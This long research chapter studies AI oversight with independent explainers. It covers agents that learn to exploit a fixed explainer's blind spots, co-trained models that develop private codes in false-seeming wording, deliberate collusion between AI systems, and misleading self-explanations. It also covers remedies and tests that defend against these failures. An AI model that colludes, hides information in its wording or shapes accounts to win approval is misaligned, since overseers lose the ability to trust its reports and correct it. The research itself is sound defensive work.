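Developers give the explainer its own reward so that it has no incentive to side with the agent. Its accounts can still come to favour the agent for several different reasons, all of which people call "collusion". The agent may learn which actions a fixed explainer describes favourably. Two models that train together may develop a private code, using wording that passes information between them even though its plain meaning is false. Two models with their own goals may also coordinate on purpose. Only this last case involves anything like an intention, and a remedy for one of these problems can be useless against another.

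### Learning a fixed explainer's habits

The ordinary reward for approval is enough to make an agent exploit an explainer whose weights never change. The explainer may be honest throughout and gain nothing, but it makes mistakes, and the agent gets more reward from actions where those mistakes make approval more likely.

Suppose, as before, that 20 of every 100 proposed clean-ups are dangerous. The explainer correctly puts the risk at 0.3 for 18 of them but reports 0.1 for the other two. A developer who tests the explainer before training the agent would find two bad approvals per hundred proposals. If the misjudged clean-ups free more disk space than the safe ones, and so earn a slightly larger immediate reward, training will make that kind of command increasingly common. The explainer's error rate can then climb steeply even though the explainer hasn't changed.

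The loan experiment, in which an agent learned what swayed a frozen decision-maker, is the most direct evidence for this. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a similar result with a fixed score in place of a fixed model. Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer of a natural language autoencoder, the model that puts activations into words, for making more claims that the reconstruction depended on. The score rose under two training methods, but a separate claim-by-claim check showed no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the score counted. This is only an analogy, because the explainer was the model being trained and the scorer was fixed, but in both cases the trained model needed no cooperation from the fixed side.

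### Private codes

Two models develop a private code only under a different kind of reward, one they share for passing information from one to the other while both are still learning. Researchers encountered this problem years ago in text classification. One model, the selector, picks a few words from a text, and a second model predicts a label from those words alone. Both are rewarded when the prediction is right, and developers hope the chosen words will explain the prediction.

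Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, point out that the pair can succeed without explaining anything. The selector could use punctuation as a code for the label, picking a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one. They saw signs of this in practice. When a review said that a beer looked "pretty gross, actually, like swamp water", a selector that had been given the likely label chose only ". looks", "no" and "no". Giving the selector the label makes such a code easier, because the selector then only has to pass the label on.

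An explainer that trains together with its reader could do the same. Suppose developers reward both models whenever the reader, seeing only the explainer's account, correctly determines whether anything still uses the old records. The models might come to use "the backup finished normally" to mean that the records are in use. The reader would answer correctly every time, but the same account would mislead a human approver. Separating the rewards would not have prevented this, because the explainer's reward never depended on approval.

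To know exactly what a correct description would be, Dingeto trained small language models from scratch on 120,000 templated stories. Each story had a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation from a point between the object and the activity, so it could contain the first three details but not the last two. Dingeto then trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor together on these activations in the standard way.

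Dingeto tested a claim by changing one stated detail to another of the same type. The claim was grounded if this made the reconstruction worse. A claim that is both grounded and false suggests a code, because the reconstructor relies on a word that doesn't mean what it appears to mean. In one story, Mia was in the forest with a compass. The verbalizer wrote that she was at the market with a mirror and went on to paint. Changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" made the reconstruction worse, while changing the true detail, "Mia", made almost no difference. This explanation scored 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

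Codes appeared in all five standard runs, three with these stories and two with a similar marketplace scenario. The share of grounded claims was higher than the share of true ones by 0.30 to 0.80. One marketplace code used a detail that the text had not yet given, so the verbalizer's statement about it could not have described the activation.

Dingeto then replaced the co-trained reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the pair's explanations. For the details that carried codes, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop did not come from a generally worse reconstructor. Another independent reconstructor, trained on differently phrased descriptions, gave nearly the same result. The codes were therefore specific to the two models that had trained together. Dingeto contrasts this with earlier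 experiments in which badly chosen incentives led language models to collude through hidden messages. Here the usual training recipe produced the codes without any reward for secrecy.

A larger explainer failed in another way. Dingeto audited 1,517 specific claims from a released verbalizer for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose explanations scored 0.84 on reconstruction. Only about 2% of the claims were grounded, or 4.2% at the most lenient threshold. These figures are lower bounds because the grounding test often misses real dependence. In a control where the activation did contain a topic, the test recovered it only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the explanations preserved 89% of the reconstruction score, while masking their content words left 4%. A code that depended on exact wording would have shown the opposite pattern, so the verbalizer seems to score well on reconstruction by conveying the gist and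 filling in the details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found little sign of codes in their own systems. The strongest evidence for private codes comes from artificial stories, although Dingeto also found many grounded but false words with Pythia-160M, a small real language model.

### Training the explained model instead

Dingeto's proposed remedy, called RECAP, changes the training of the model that the explainer describes. Developers choose some facts in advance and attach simple predictors that must recover those facts from the model's internal state. The model then trains to minimise

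loss on predicting text + w · loss on recovering the chosen facts

where w sets how much the second term counts. The predictors read the activation directly, so there is no text in between in which a code could form.

With the story and marketplace models, this removed the codes in all five runs, and newly trained verbalizers stated the chosen facts almost perfectly. The models still predicted text almost as well as before. The improvement was smaller on Pythia-160M, where the verbalizer's stated words were true 44% of the time, up from 6%, but the gap between grounded and true claims only narrowed from 0.42 to 0.33. A separate probe, a simple classifier fitted afterwards to the same activations, identified the facts more reliably than the verbalizer stated them.

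For the clean-up, developers could make "another program uses these records" one of the chosen facts while the agent is still in training. A probe could then check what the explainer writes about it. This wouldn't help with a danger that nobody had thought to include, and developers can't add it to an agent whose weights are already frozen. The predictors also have to stay in use during later training. When Dingeto continued training Pythia without them, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps, though applying them at every tenth step kept most of it. Finally, RECAP makes a fact readable but doesn't show that the model acts on it, and altering the stored facts barely changed the model's behaviour.

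Training the explainer for longer is not a safe alternative. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether natural language autoencoders could reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled a model, or catch a silent fabrication. Scores on every test improved early in training, but further training could lower some of them. They also developed extensions that reduce false claims, which give developers better options than longer training.

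### Coordination on purpose

Deliberate coordination would require the models to have goals beyond the reward for a single action or account. If developers made the explainer by copying an agent that already had an unwanted goal of this kind, the explainer would start with the same goal and have a reason to describe the agent's proposals favorably, even if it received nothing in return. The explainer's own training might remove the goal, but rewarding accurate accounts wouldn't necessarily do so.

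It is easier to test whether models can coordinate than whether they would choose to. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) studied agents in a simulated market, under conditions that included open collusion, collusion through a joint reward, and a covert code. Its test paraphrases a message and compares how the intended partner and an uninvolved outsider react. If the wording carries a code, the paraphrase changes the partner's behaviour but not the outsider's. The test detected the code, but its score stayed near zero when agents colluded openly or through a joint reward. It also can't detect a code carried by a message's meaning, because paraphrasing preserves the meaning. A developer who finds no private code therefore hasn't ruled out collusion.

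From outside, deliberate coordination could look the same as an agent exploiting the explainer's blind spot, because in both cases the approver reads a favourable account of a bad action. To tell them apart, a developer could show the explainer the same command several times and change only which model is said to have proposed it. A blind spot should affect all the accounts equally. If the explainer describes the command more favourably when it is attributed to a copy of itself, that suggests coordination, though an ordinary bias towards familiar work could also be the cause.

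### Owners, supervisors and workers

Economists have a theory of side deals for a similar trio: an owner, a worker, and a supervisor who knows more about the work than the owner does. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) describes the model, which Jean Tirole published in 1986. Conditions are sometimes good, meaning that the worker can produce a lot with little effort. The owner has to pay a bonus in good conditions to stop the worker from pretending they are bad and slacking. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that conditions are good. An owner who has this proof no longer needs to pay the bonus. The supervisor can hide the proof but cannot forge it.

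Say the bonus is worth 20. A supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by hiding the proof, so any bribe between 0 and 20 leaves both supervisor and worker better off. The owner can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor at least 20 for producing the proof. If proof turns up half the time, the owner can cut the fixed salary by 10 and pay the same on average. But the supervisor's income now depends on luck, and a supervisor who dislikes risk will want extra pay for that. The owner can also reduce the bonus to 10, which halves the reward needed, but then the worker has less reason to work hard. So unless the supervisor is indifferent to risk, preventing the deal means paying a risk premium, getting less effort from the worker, or both.

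A supervisor who always sides with the worker can still be useful in this model, because they will gladly produce proof that conditions are bad when they are. The same would be true of an explainer biased toward the agent. If a genuine log proved that nothing had read the old records, the explainer would show it to the approver, so its failure to show one would be a reason for suspicion.

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) argues that side payments in practice are mostly favours, because money leaves evidence. Workers avoid strikes and complaints when their foreman is lenient, and defence contractors give jobs to officials they have dealt with. No court enforces such deals, so they depend largely on both sides expecting to meet again. Organisations respond by moving supervisors around, bringing in outside auditors and replacing supervisors' judgement with fixed rules. Each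 of these measures loses something, such as a long-serving supervisor's knowledge of the work.

Side deals are harder to arrange when the parties hide things from each other. *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) analysed colluders with private information. According to Che and Kim's summary of the result, the owner can prevent collusion without any loss if that information is uncorrelated. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) found that preventing collusion reduces efficiency when the information is positively correlated. The owner would like to check one person's report against the other's, but colluders can defeat the check by agreeing on what to report. An agent and an explainer that read the same files and come from the same base model are probably closer to the correlated case, although these theorems concern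 people deciding on public goods.

Several of the theory's assumptions change when the parties are trained models.

| Assumption in the theory | Does it hold for an agent and an explainer? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains if the supervisor hides evidence | Yes, the agent gains approval |
| The worker can pay the supervisor | Mostly not, because developers set the explainer's reward, though an agent could make the explainer's task easier by acting predictably |
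| Repeated dealings enforce the deal | Only if the models remember earlier cases or training links their rewards |
| The supervisor dislikes risk | No, since ordinary RL favours the highest average reward |
| Evidence can't be forged | True of a log the approver can open, but not of the explainer's own prose |
| The two have separate interests | Not necessarily, if one is a copy of the other |
| Each works out the best response to the contract | Not reliably, since training responds only to rewards the model has received |

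On balance, bribery seems less of a danger between an agent and an explainer than between people. A smaller reward should also be enough to get evidence from an explainer, because it needs no extra compensation for risk. The theory helps least when the agent and the explainer are copies of the same model with the same goal, since its remedies work by making side deals unprofitable and these copies can cooperate without one.

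### Drexler's argument about many systems

Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can get trustworthy answers from AI systems they don't trust individually, because collusion among many differing systems is hard to sustain. A later restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, lists the conditions that disrupt collusion. There should be many systems with different histories and opposed objectives, and a single defector should be enough to make collusion fail. The systems should communicate only through narrow channels, make one-off decisions, and lack shared knowledge of their situation. Drexler adds that developers have ordinary reasons to build systems this way, since varied critics also find more mistakes.

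Adding reviewers helps more when the reviewers differ from one another. Suppose each reviewer has a 0.8 chance of keeping quiet about a dangerous clean-up, and one report is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them keep quiet is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, with five reviewers and about 0.01 with 20. If the 20 are identical copies that always respond alike, the probability is still 0.8.

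Critics reply that if 20 systems far more intelligent than people could all do better by cooperating, they may well find a way to cooperate that their designers did not foresee. Without exchanging messages, each might predict how the others reason, then cooperate with those it expects to do the same. The critics add that giving the systems different goals would not prevent this, because two such systems can still both gain from a bargain. Only exactly opposed goals would rule out a bargain, and nobody knows how to give a trained model a precisely specified goal.

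Drexler answers that this argument dismisses a whole class of designs without proving anything about them. He claims that some arrangements resist collusion, and pointing out others that fail doesn't refute that. Copies of a model, for instance, should count as one source of information. A critic objects that developers still need to know which arrangements are likely to work, and that language models trained on much the same text share a great deal of knowledge.

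Drexler's argument about large, carefully designed groups gives little support to the simplest form of independent explainer, which pairs one agent with one explainer. The two may be copies of the same model, and they interact thousands of times during training. One commentator who finds the argument convincing for such groups thinks two very capable systems without those constraints would almost certainly collude. That prediction is speculative for current models, but it suggests adding reviewers that differ from each other rather than relying on a single pair.

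### Which remedies help

The best-supported remedy for private codes is to train the evaluator separately from the pair, since replacing the reconstructor exposed the codes and removed most of their effect. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) lists milder measures from text classification, such as giving the two models different learning rates or adding modules that see the full text. Separate training doesn't stop an agent from learning a fixed explainer's habits, because the agent only needs to see which proposals are approved. To detect this, a developer could keep a second explainer out of the agent's training and compare the two explainers from time to time. If they increasingly disagree about the agent's proposals, the agent has probably found the first one's weak points. This check stops working once the second explainer's accounts start to affect the agent's reward.

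Using a different model family for the explainer should make inherited goals and shared conventions less likely. Drexler argues for such diversity but does not measure how much it helps. The paraphrase-test paper proposes a way to find out, which is to repeat the test with an outsider from another provider that has read the same messages. If the difference between partner and outsider grows, the code probably depends on shared weights. An explainer from another family loses ready access to the agent's activations, and it may still share blind spots that come from similar training text.

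Rival explainers can discourage a code by removing the advantage of using it. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), one selector picks words that support the correct label, while another picks words that support the wrong label and tries to make them pass as genuine evidence. Any review contains a comma, so the second selector can easily copy a code based on punctuation, and the first does better by choosing real evidence. Hudson's zero-sum scores use rivalry between forecasters for a similar purpose. However, opposed rewards don't guarantee opposed goals, so rivalry is weaker protection against two models that already share a goal.

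Yu and colleagues used a different opponent, which receives only the words that the selector left out. The selector loses reward if this opponent can still predict the label. In the clean-up, a third model would receive everything in the database logs that the explainer had not reported and predict whether the records were in use. A correct prediction based on the billing program's entries would show that the explainer had omitted something important. Of these remedies, this one comes closest to penalising the omission that has caused trouble throughout the example. The method needs training cases with known answers, and Yu and colleagues tested it only on small tasks such as beer reviews.

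Developers can also reward the explainer for reporting faults, as the owner pays the supervisor for proof. Unlike Tirole's supervisor, an explainer can make up a fault, so developers should reward it only when someone confirms the report, and should penalize false alarms. With +1 for a confirmed fault and −0.25 for a false alarm, an explainer that assigns probability p to a fault expects p − 0.25(1 − p) from reporting it, which is positive when p is above 0.2. The fault should be something a person can check whether or not the clean-up runs, such as "a program read these records last week".

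This reward can also correct a weakness of freezing the explainer. A frozen explainer can't develop a code with the agent, but it also can't learn from the agent's newest proposals. An explainer that keeps training on confirmed faults can catch up with an agent that has found its blind spots, and the two models share no reward that would encourage them to develop a code. The explainer will learn much less about faults that nobody can confirm.

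## When the explainer is weaker than the agent or cannot see inside it

An explainer with the right reward and no link to the agent can still fail because it doesn't know enough. It may be unable to follow the agent's reasons. For example, the clean-up might be safe only because of how three backup systems interact, and a small explainer could read every configuration file without noticing the interaction. An explainer may also lack access to the agent's reasons. The agent might notice the billing program's log entry, write nothing about it and propose a single command. Even a very capable explainer couldn't work out what the agent had noticed from the command alone.

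Using a stronger model as the explainer helps if the current one lacks ability, but not if it lacks access, so a developer needs to know which it lacks. One test is to give the explainer the agent's files and notes and see whether it predicts the agent's behaviour better. If it does, it lacked access. If it doesn't, but a stronger model with the same material does, the first explainer probably lacked ability.

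### What only the model itself can report

A model has privileged access if it can describe its own workings better than other models can. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this to hunger, which you can feel directly but other people have to infer from your face or words. A language model's correct self-report may rest on the same sort of inference an outsider would make. For example, one model could correctly report its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, but a different model that read the same prompt and output could infer it just as well.

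An independent explainer is at a disadvantage only when the agent can report something that a well-informed outsider can't infer.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this disadvantage directly in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They used interpretability procedures, which are experiments on a model's internals, to answer questions about a target model, then trained several explainers to give those answers in words. The main target was Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights.

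In the first task, the explainers described features, which are directions in the target's activations that respond to particular kinds of text. If a feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The researchers inserted each feature into the explainer at the point where a word would normally enter and asked what it meant. Explainers whose internal format differed from the target's also learned a projection, a set of weights that converts the target's activations into the explainer's format.

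The table gives two scores, both scaled to 100. The first score covers 1,550 features held out of training. A judge model compared each feature's description with a reference description. The second score covers whole activations, which combine many features and were also absent from training. It is the correlation between where a description implied the activation pattern would occur in a text and where it did occur.

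| Explainer | Relation to the target | Held-out features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | The same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Close sibling | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The target after further training to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unrelated, similar size | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Larger relative | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, inputs aligned first | Larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
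| Lookup of the most similar training feature | Not a model | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The largest explainer did worst until the researchers trained its projection in advance to line up the two models' activations on ordinary text. This closed most of the gap on held-out features and more than half of it on whole activations, so much of the disadvantage of using an unrelated explainer came from the mismatch between the models' activations. The researchers did not do this training for Qwen3-8B, so its scores may understate what an unrelated explainer could do. However, on whole activations the simple lookup beat both Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter model, even after the latter's projection had this training. A developer who gives activations to an unrelated explainer should at least check that it does better than a lookup.

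The results were similar with Gemma-2-9B as the target. Gemma scored 43.5 when explaining its own features, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5 on the same features. The instruction-trained version of Gemma scored 57.1, so a closely related model that is better at putting things into words can explain a model's features better than the model itself can. The scores for held-out features also understate how good the descriptions were. When Li and colleagues examined 100 zero-scoring descriptions of Llama's features, only about 27% were clear mistakes by the explainer. The most common cause of a zero was a poor reference description.

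A model also needs less training to explain itself than another model needs to explain it. With under 1% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 89% of its final score on whole activations, while Qwen reached 46% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

In two further tasks, the explainers predicted the results of experiments on Qwen3-8B. In the first, the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a different sentence. Qwen predicted the outcome exactly 64.0% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 54.1%. In the second, they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question. Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%, although both read the same text. Before this training, Qwen was right only 8.9% of the time, so privileged access may be of little use until a model has learned to report what it can access.

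Qwen may have done well on the hint task by working out how it would answer without the hint. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could have produced an earlier result of this kind by simulating itself, which requires privileged access but no monitoring of its own states. Simulation would be good enough for an approver if the predictions were right.

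### Self-explanations against outside explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested ordinary written explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model might read a short patient profile, say whether the patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guessed what the first would say about a similar patient whose profile differed in one or two details. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

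(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% gains 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so it scores 30%. Self-explanations scored between 11% and 37%.

The researchers then replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The predictors came from neither family.

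| Model family | Own explanation | Outside explanation | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations did better in every model family, even against explanations from stronger models. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave a company. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short tenure, while Sonnet cited low pay, a junior post, age and education. The researchers then changed the profile to show more education and a longer tenure. All five predictors guessed GPT-5.2's new answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from Sonnet's.

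Still, the outside explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Part of the remaining advantage may come from the models' written reasoning, which an outside explainer could also read. However, the Gemma models write no such reasoning and still had a small advantage.

These numbers suggest that a company loses little by using an outside explainer, but the test conditions were favorable to outside explainers. Each had already given the same answer as the model it explained, so it probably had similar reasons. An outside explainer would find it harder to explain a proposal it would never have made. The conditions were also favorable to self-explanations, because nothing rewarded the models for misleading anyone. Even so, in the ten models for which Mayne and colleagues report the figure, about 6 to 15% of self-explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2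 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it avoided taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

### When outsiders do just as well

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no privileged access in a broader test. They collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations and had an AI investigator look for the cause by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

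The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 24,000 questions about themselves, and trained separate copies on the same number about each other. For both models, the other model did as well as the model itself. Li and colleagues had found an advantage for the model itself on the hint task with the same pair. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or that a model facing such varied questions needs more training before its self-knowledge helps.

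Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did about as well as the trained models just by reading the conversation, so in this test ability made up for lack of access. Giving it tools that read the target's activations did not help. The cause appeared explicitly in the output of one of these tools, a natural language autoencoder, for only 3 of 479 edits that had changed the behaviour.

However, every behaviour in this test had a cause that someone could find by editing the prompt. Editing the prompt might not reveal an agent's unstated expectation that the approver will overlook the billing program. A company that wants to explain the most capable agent available also has no stronger model to use. Karvonen and colleagues note that only a model of roughly equal ability could investigate a frontier model. When they had a large Qwen model investigate itself, training on the results still improved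 its predictions.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another survey, reports that an explainer built from the target model usually interprets activations better than one built from a different model. These findings are compatible because the advantage is large when the explainer reads activations, but ranges from 25 percentage points on the hint task to zero when it only predicts behaviour from text.

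### Choosing between access and independence

The models best able to read an agent's activations are therefore its close relatives, which may also share its blind spots or unwanted goals. A possible compromise is to use a sibling model that is trained separately. If developers copy the agent before approval training begins, the copy won't learn from that training the habits that approval rewards, such as leaving out risks.

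Llama-3-8B's scores suggest that a sibling need not lose any access. But Llama-3-8B differs from its target mainly in ordinary training on longer and more multilingual text, and long training on approval might make two models differ more. Li and colleagues found that explainers generally did better the more closely their activations resembled the target's. By one measure, the similarity was 94% for Llama-3-8B, 54% for the aligned 70-billion-parameter model and close to zero for Qwen. A developer could track this similarity as the agent trains and retrain the explainer when it falls.

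A sibling might also explain itself instead of the agent. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain how its original version responded to hints. A second term in the loss was meant to keep its ordinary behaviour close to the original, but the behaviour still drifted somewhat. Where the two versions behaved differently, the explanations matched the new version 79% of the time, compared with 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. In another run, all the training explanations described Llama, whose correct explanations agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted Llama's.

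Guo and colleagues find this encouraging for self-explanation, because a model's explanations can keep up with changes in its behaviour without new training data. But it is also a reason to worry about using a sibling explainer. The agent may have proposed the clean-up because similar proposals had won approval, while the sibling would have proposed it only because the records were old. When asked about the agent, the sibling might give its own, more innocent reason.

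When the researchers dropped the term that kept the model's behaviour from changing, the effect reversed, and the model explained its original version better than it explained itself. An explainer only has to explain, so developers could leave that term out. They could also regularly add new examples of the current agent's behaviour.

### An explainer much stronger than the approver

A company could close the gap in ability by using a very strong explainer, but the approver may then be unable to check its explanations. In experiments by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised the accuracy of the three weaker predictors by 11 to 12 percentage points and that of the two stronger ones by about 5 points. With explanations, the weaker predictors were right 77 to 80% of the time, about as often as the stronger ones without them. A weak approver therefore stands to gain the most from an explainer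 but also depends on it the most.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations of their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Presumably the strong readers already had good guesses and abandoned some of them. A company that tested such an explainer only on a weak approver would see an improvement and might not notice the false claims.

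Training the explainer against the approver's judgement also has limits. OpenAI's legibility training collapsed when the verifier was far weaker than the prover. A strong explainer is safest when it points to evidence that a less capable approver can still check, such as a particular line in the access log.

### A weak approver that learns from results

A weak approver could learn from experience which accounts to trust. A discussion among readers of the MONA work explored a similar idea, in which a trusted but weaker model makes the decisions and a stronger, untrusted model advises it. The stronger model is rewarded when the weaker one approves of the advice, whatever happens afterwards, so it would earn nothing for ideas whose merits the weaker model can't recognize.

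The main objection was that the result depends on how developers train the weaker model. If they train it to succeed at the task, it learns to accept all the advice and no longer constrains the stronger model. If they don't train it, the stronger model learns to answer the weaker model's questions in advance and anticipate its preferences, which is much the same as MONA.

The proposer replied that if the weaker model accepted everything, the stronger model would get no useful reward and would produce impressive-sounding nonsense, which the weaker model would have no reason to keep accepting. The objector thought the stronger model would instead end up suggesting whatever earns the most reward, and the weaker one would carry it out. The proposer conceded this for an extremely capable decider that cares only about reward, and agreed that the case depends largely on whatever makes the weaker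 model trustworthy. Both were open to training the weaker model a little as a fallback if MONA proved too limited.

In the database example, a weak approver would learn to accept everything quite quickly. Say a successful clean-up is worth 1 to the company and a loss costs 4. These values match the approver's limit, because at a risk of 0.2 the expected value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. A clean-up with a risk of 0.05 is then worth 0.75 on average, and one with a risk of 0.3 is worth −0.5. With 80 of the first kind and 20 of the second, accepting all of them yields

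80 × 0.75 − 20 × 0.5 = 50

Refusing every action yields nothing. Refusing only the dangerous ones would yield 60, but an approver that can't tell which actions are dangerous can't learn to do that, and learns to approve everything instead.

Training on results does less harm when the gap in ability is small, because an approver that can follow the explanations could learn the better policy. This training would still bring outcomes back into the agent's reward, along with any flaws in how the company measures them.

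### Refusing actions that the explainer cannot account for

A simpler rule is to refuse any action the explainer can't explain. The rule needs a test of what counts as an explanation, because an explainer can write something plausible about almost anything. In a test suggested by Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, the explainer predicts how the agent would respond to edited versions of the database, and developers then run the agent on them. If the predictions fail, the approver treats the action as unexplained, however convincing the explanation is. An investigation with 5 to 15 edits cost Karvonen and colleagues one or two dollars, which is cheap for checking a permanent deletion but expensive for checking every routine command. Passing the test shows only that the explainer understands the agent's choice, so the approver still has to judge whether the agent's reasons are good.

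The rule also blocks good actions. Suppose the explainer can account for 72 of the 80 safer clean-ups and wrongly makes 5 of the 20 dangerous ones look acceptable. With the same values as before, the company gets 72 × 0.75 − 5 × 0.5 = 51.5, slightly more than the 50 it would get by approving everything. If the explainer can account for only 64 of the safer ones, the company gets 45.5, less than it would get without the rule. It breaks even when the explainer can account for 70. If losses were larger, the rule would be worthwhile even with a weaker explainer.

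As agents improve, a fixed explainer will probably be able to explain fewer of their good proposals, and the ones it can't explain may be the most valuable. Training with MONA also gives up moves like AlphaGo's Move 37, but here the explainer's understanding sets the limit as well as the approver's. Applying the rule during training also changes the agent, which will learn to prefer actions that the explainer can explain. This is useful if those actions are simpler and safer, but harmful if they are merely easy for the explainer to find innocent reasons for.

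A company can limit the downside of refusing unexplained actions by refusing only the irreversible versions. The approver could tell the agent to move the old records to an archive for a year instead of deleting them. If the billing program then fails, someone can restore the records, even though nobody understood the original proposal.

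## Whether approvers decide better with an independent explanation

An explanation is useful to an approver only if it leads to better decisions. Accurately explaining why a clean-up command is dangerous doesn't help if the approver would have refused it anyway or ignores the explanation. Evaluations should therefore measure the decision gain, which is how much better the approver decides with the explanation than after seeing the proposed action alone. It has two parts, the change in correct approvals and the change in correct refusals, and an explanation can improve one while making the other worse.

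### What an explanation is worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, put this on a formal footing. They start from a decision task, in which someone chooses an action without knowing some fact about the world, and a utility function gives a value to each combination of action and fact. They then define three quantities:

theoretic value = R(all information) − R(base rate)

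complementary value = R(all information) − R(unaided human decisions)

behavioural value = B(with explanation) − B(without it)

R is the expected utility of an ideal decision-maker who has the information in brackets, and B is the average utility real people achieve. The behavioural value is the decision gain, and it can be negative. The other two measure how much room for improvement there was.

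Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation computed entirely from information they already have. It can only help people who failed to use that information. An explainer that reads the access log can do more, because it can report facts the approver has not seen.

As before, approving a safer clean-up is worth 0.75 and approving a dangerous one is worth −0.5. Approving everything yields 50 and perfect decisions yield 60, so the theoretic value is 10. The following comparison of two invented explainers assumes that an approver who sees only the commands is rather cautious.

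| What the approver sees | Safer clean-ups approved (of 80) | Dangerous clean-ups approved (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command alone | 60 | 10 | 70 | 40 |
| Command and reassuring account | 66 | 16 | 70 | 41.5 |
| Command and informative account | 66 | 4 | 82 | 47.5 |

Suppose the reassuring account also raises the approver's average confidence from 70% to 85%. The approver is still right 70% of the time, so they have become overconfident. If they open the access log only when they are less than 80% sure, they will open it less often.

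Yet the total value rises by 1.5, because the unaided approver did worse than someone who approved everything, so any push towards saying yes helps. Guo and colleagues warn about this case, in which telling people the base rate could improve their decisions. The result also depends on the stakes. If each loss were 9 instead of 4, the same change in approvals would cut the total from 10 to 1. A study of explanations should therefore report both kinds of error as well as an overall score.

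Guo and colleagues reanalysed two older experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake with the help of a model's prediction. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Much of the benefit may therefore have had little to do with the explanation's content. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies, which found that adding explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

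### Relying on wrong advice

Recent experiments suggest that the average gain is so small because explanations often make people accept more advice, whether right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved accuracy by helping people accept correct advice, but did not help them override wrong advice. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the advice more, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An approver might make the same mistake when an agent and its explainer agree.

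In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions on which a model was least confident. Showing them the model's two likeliest answers, with brief explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, but the smaller gain was not statistically significant. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on the AI without improving average accuracy or calibration.

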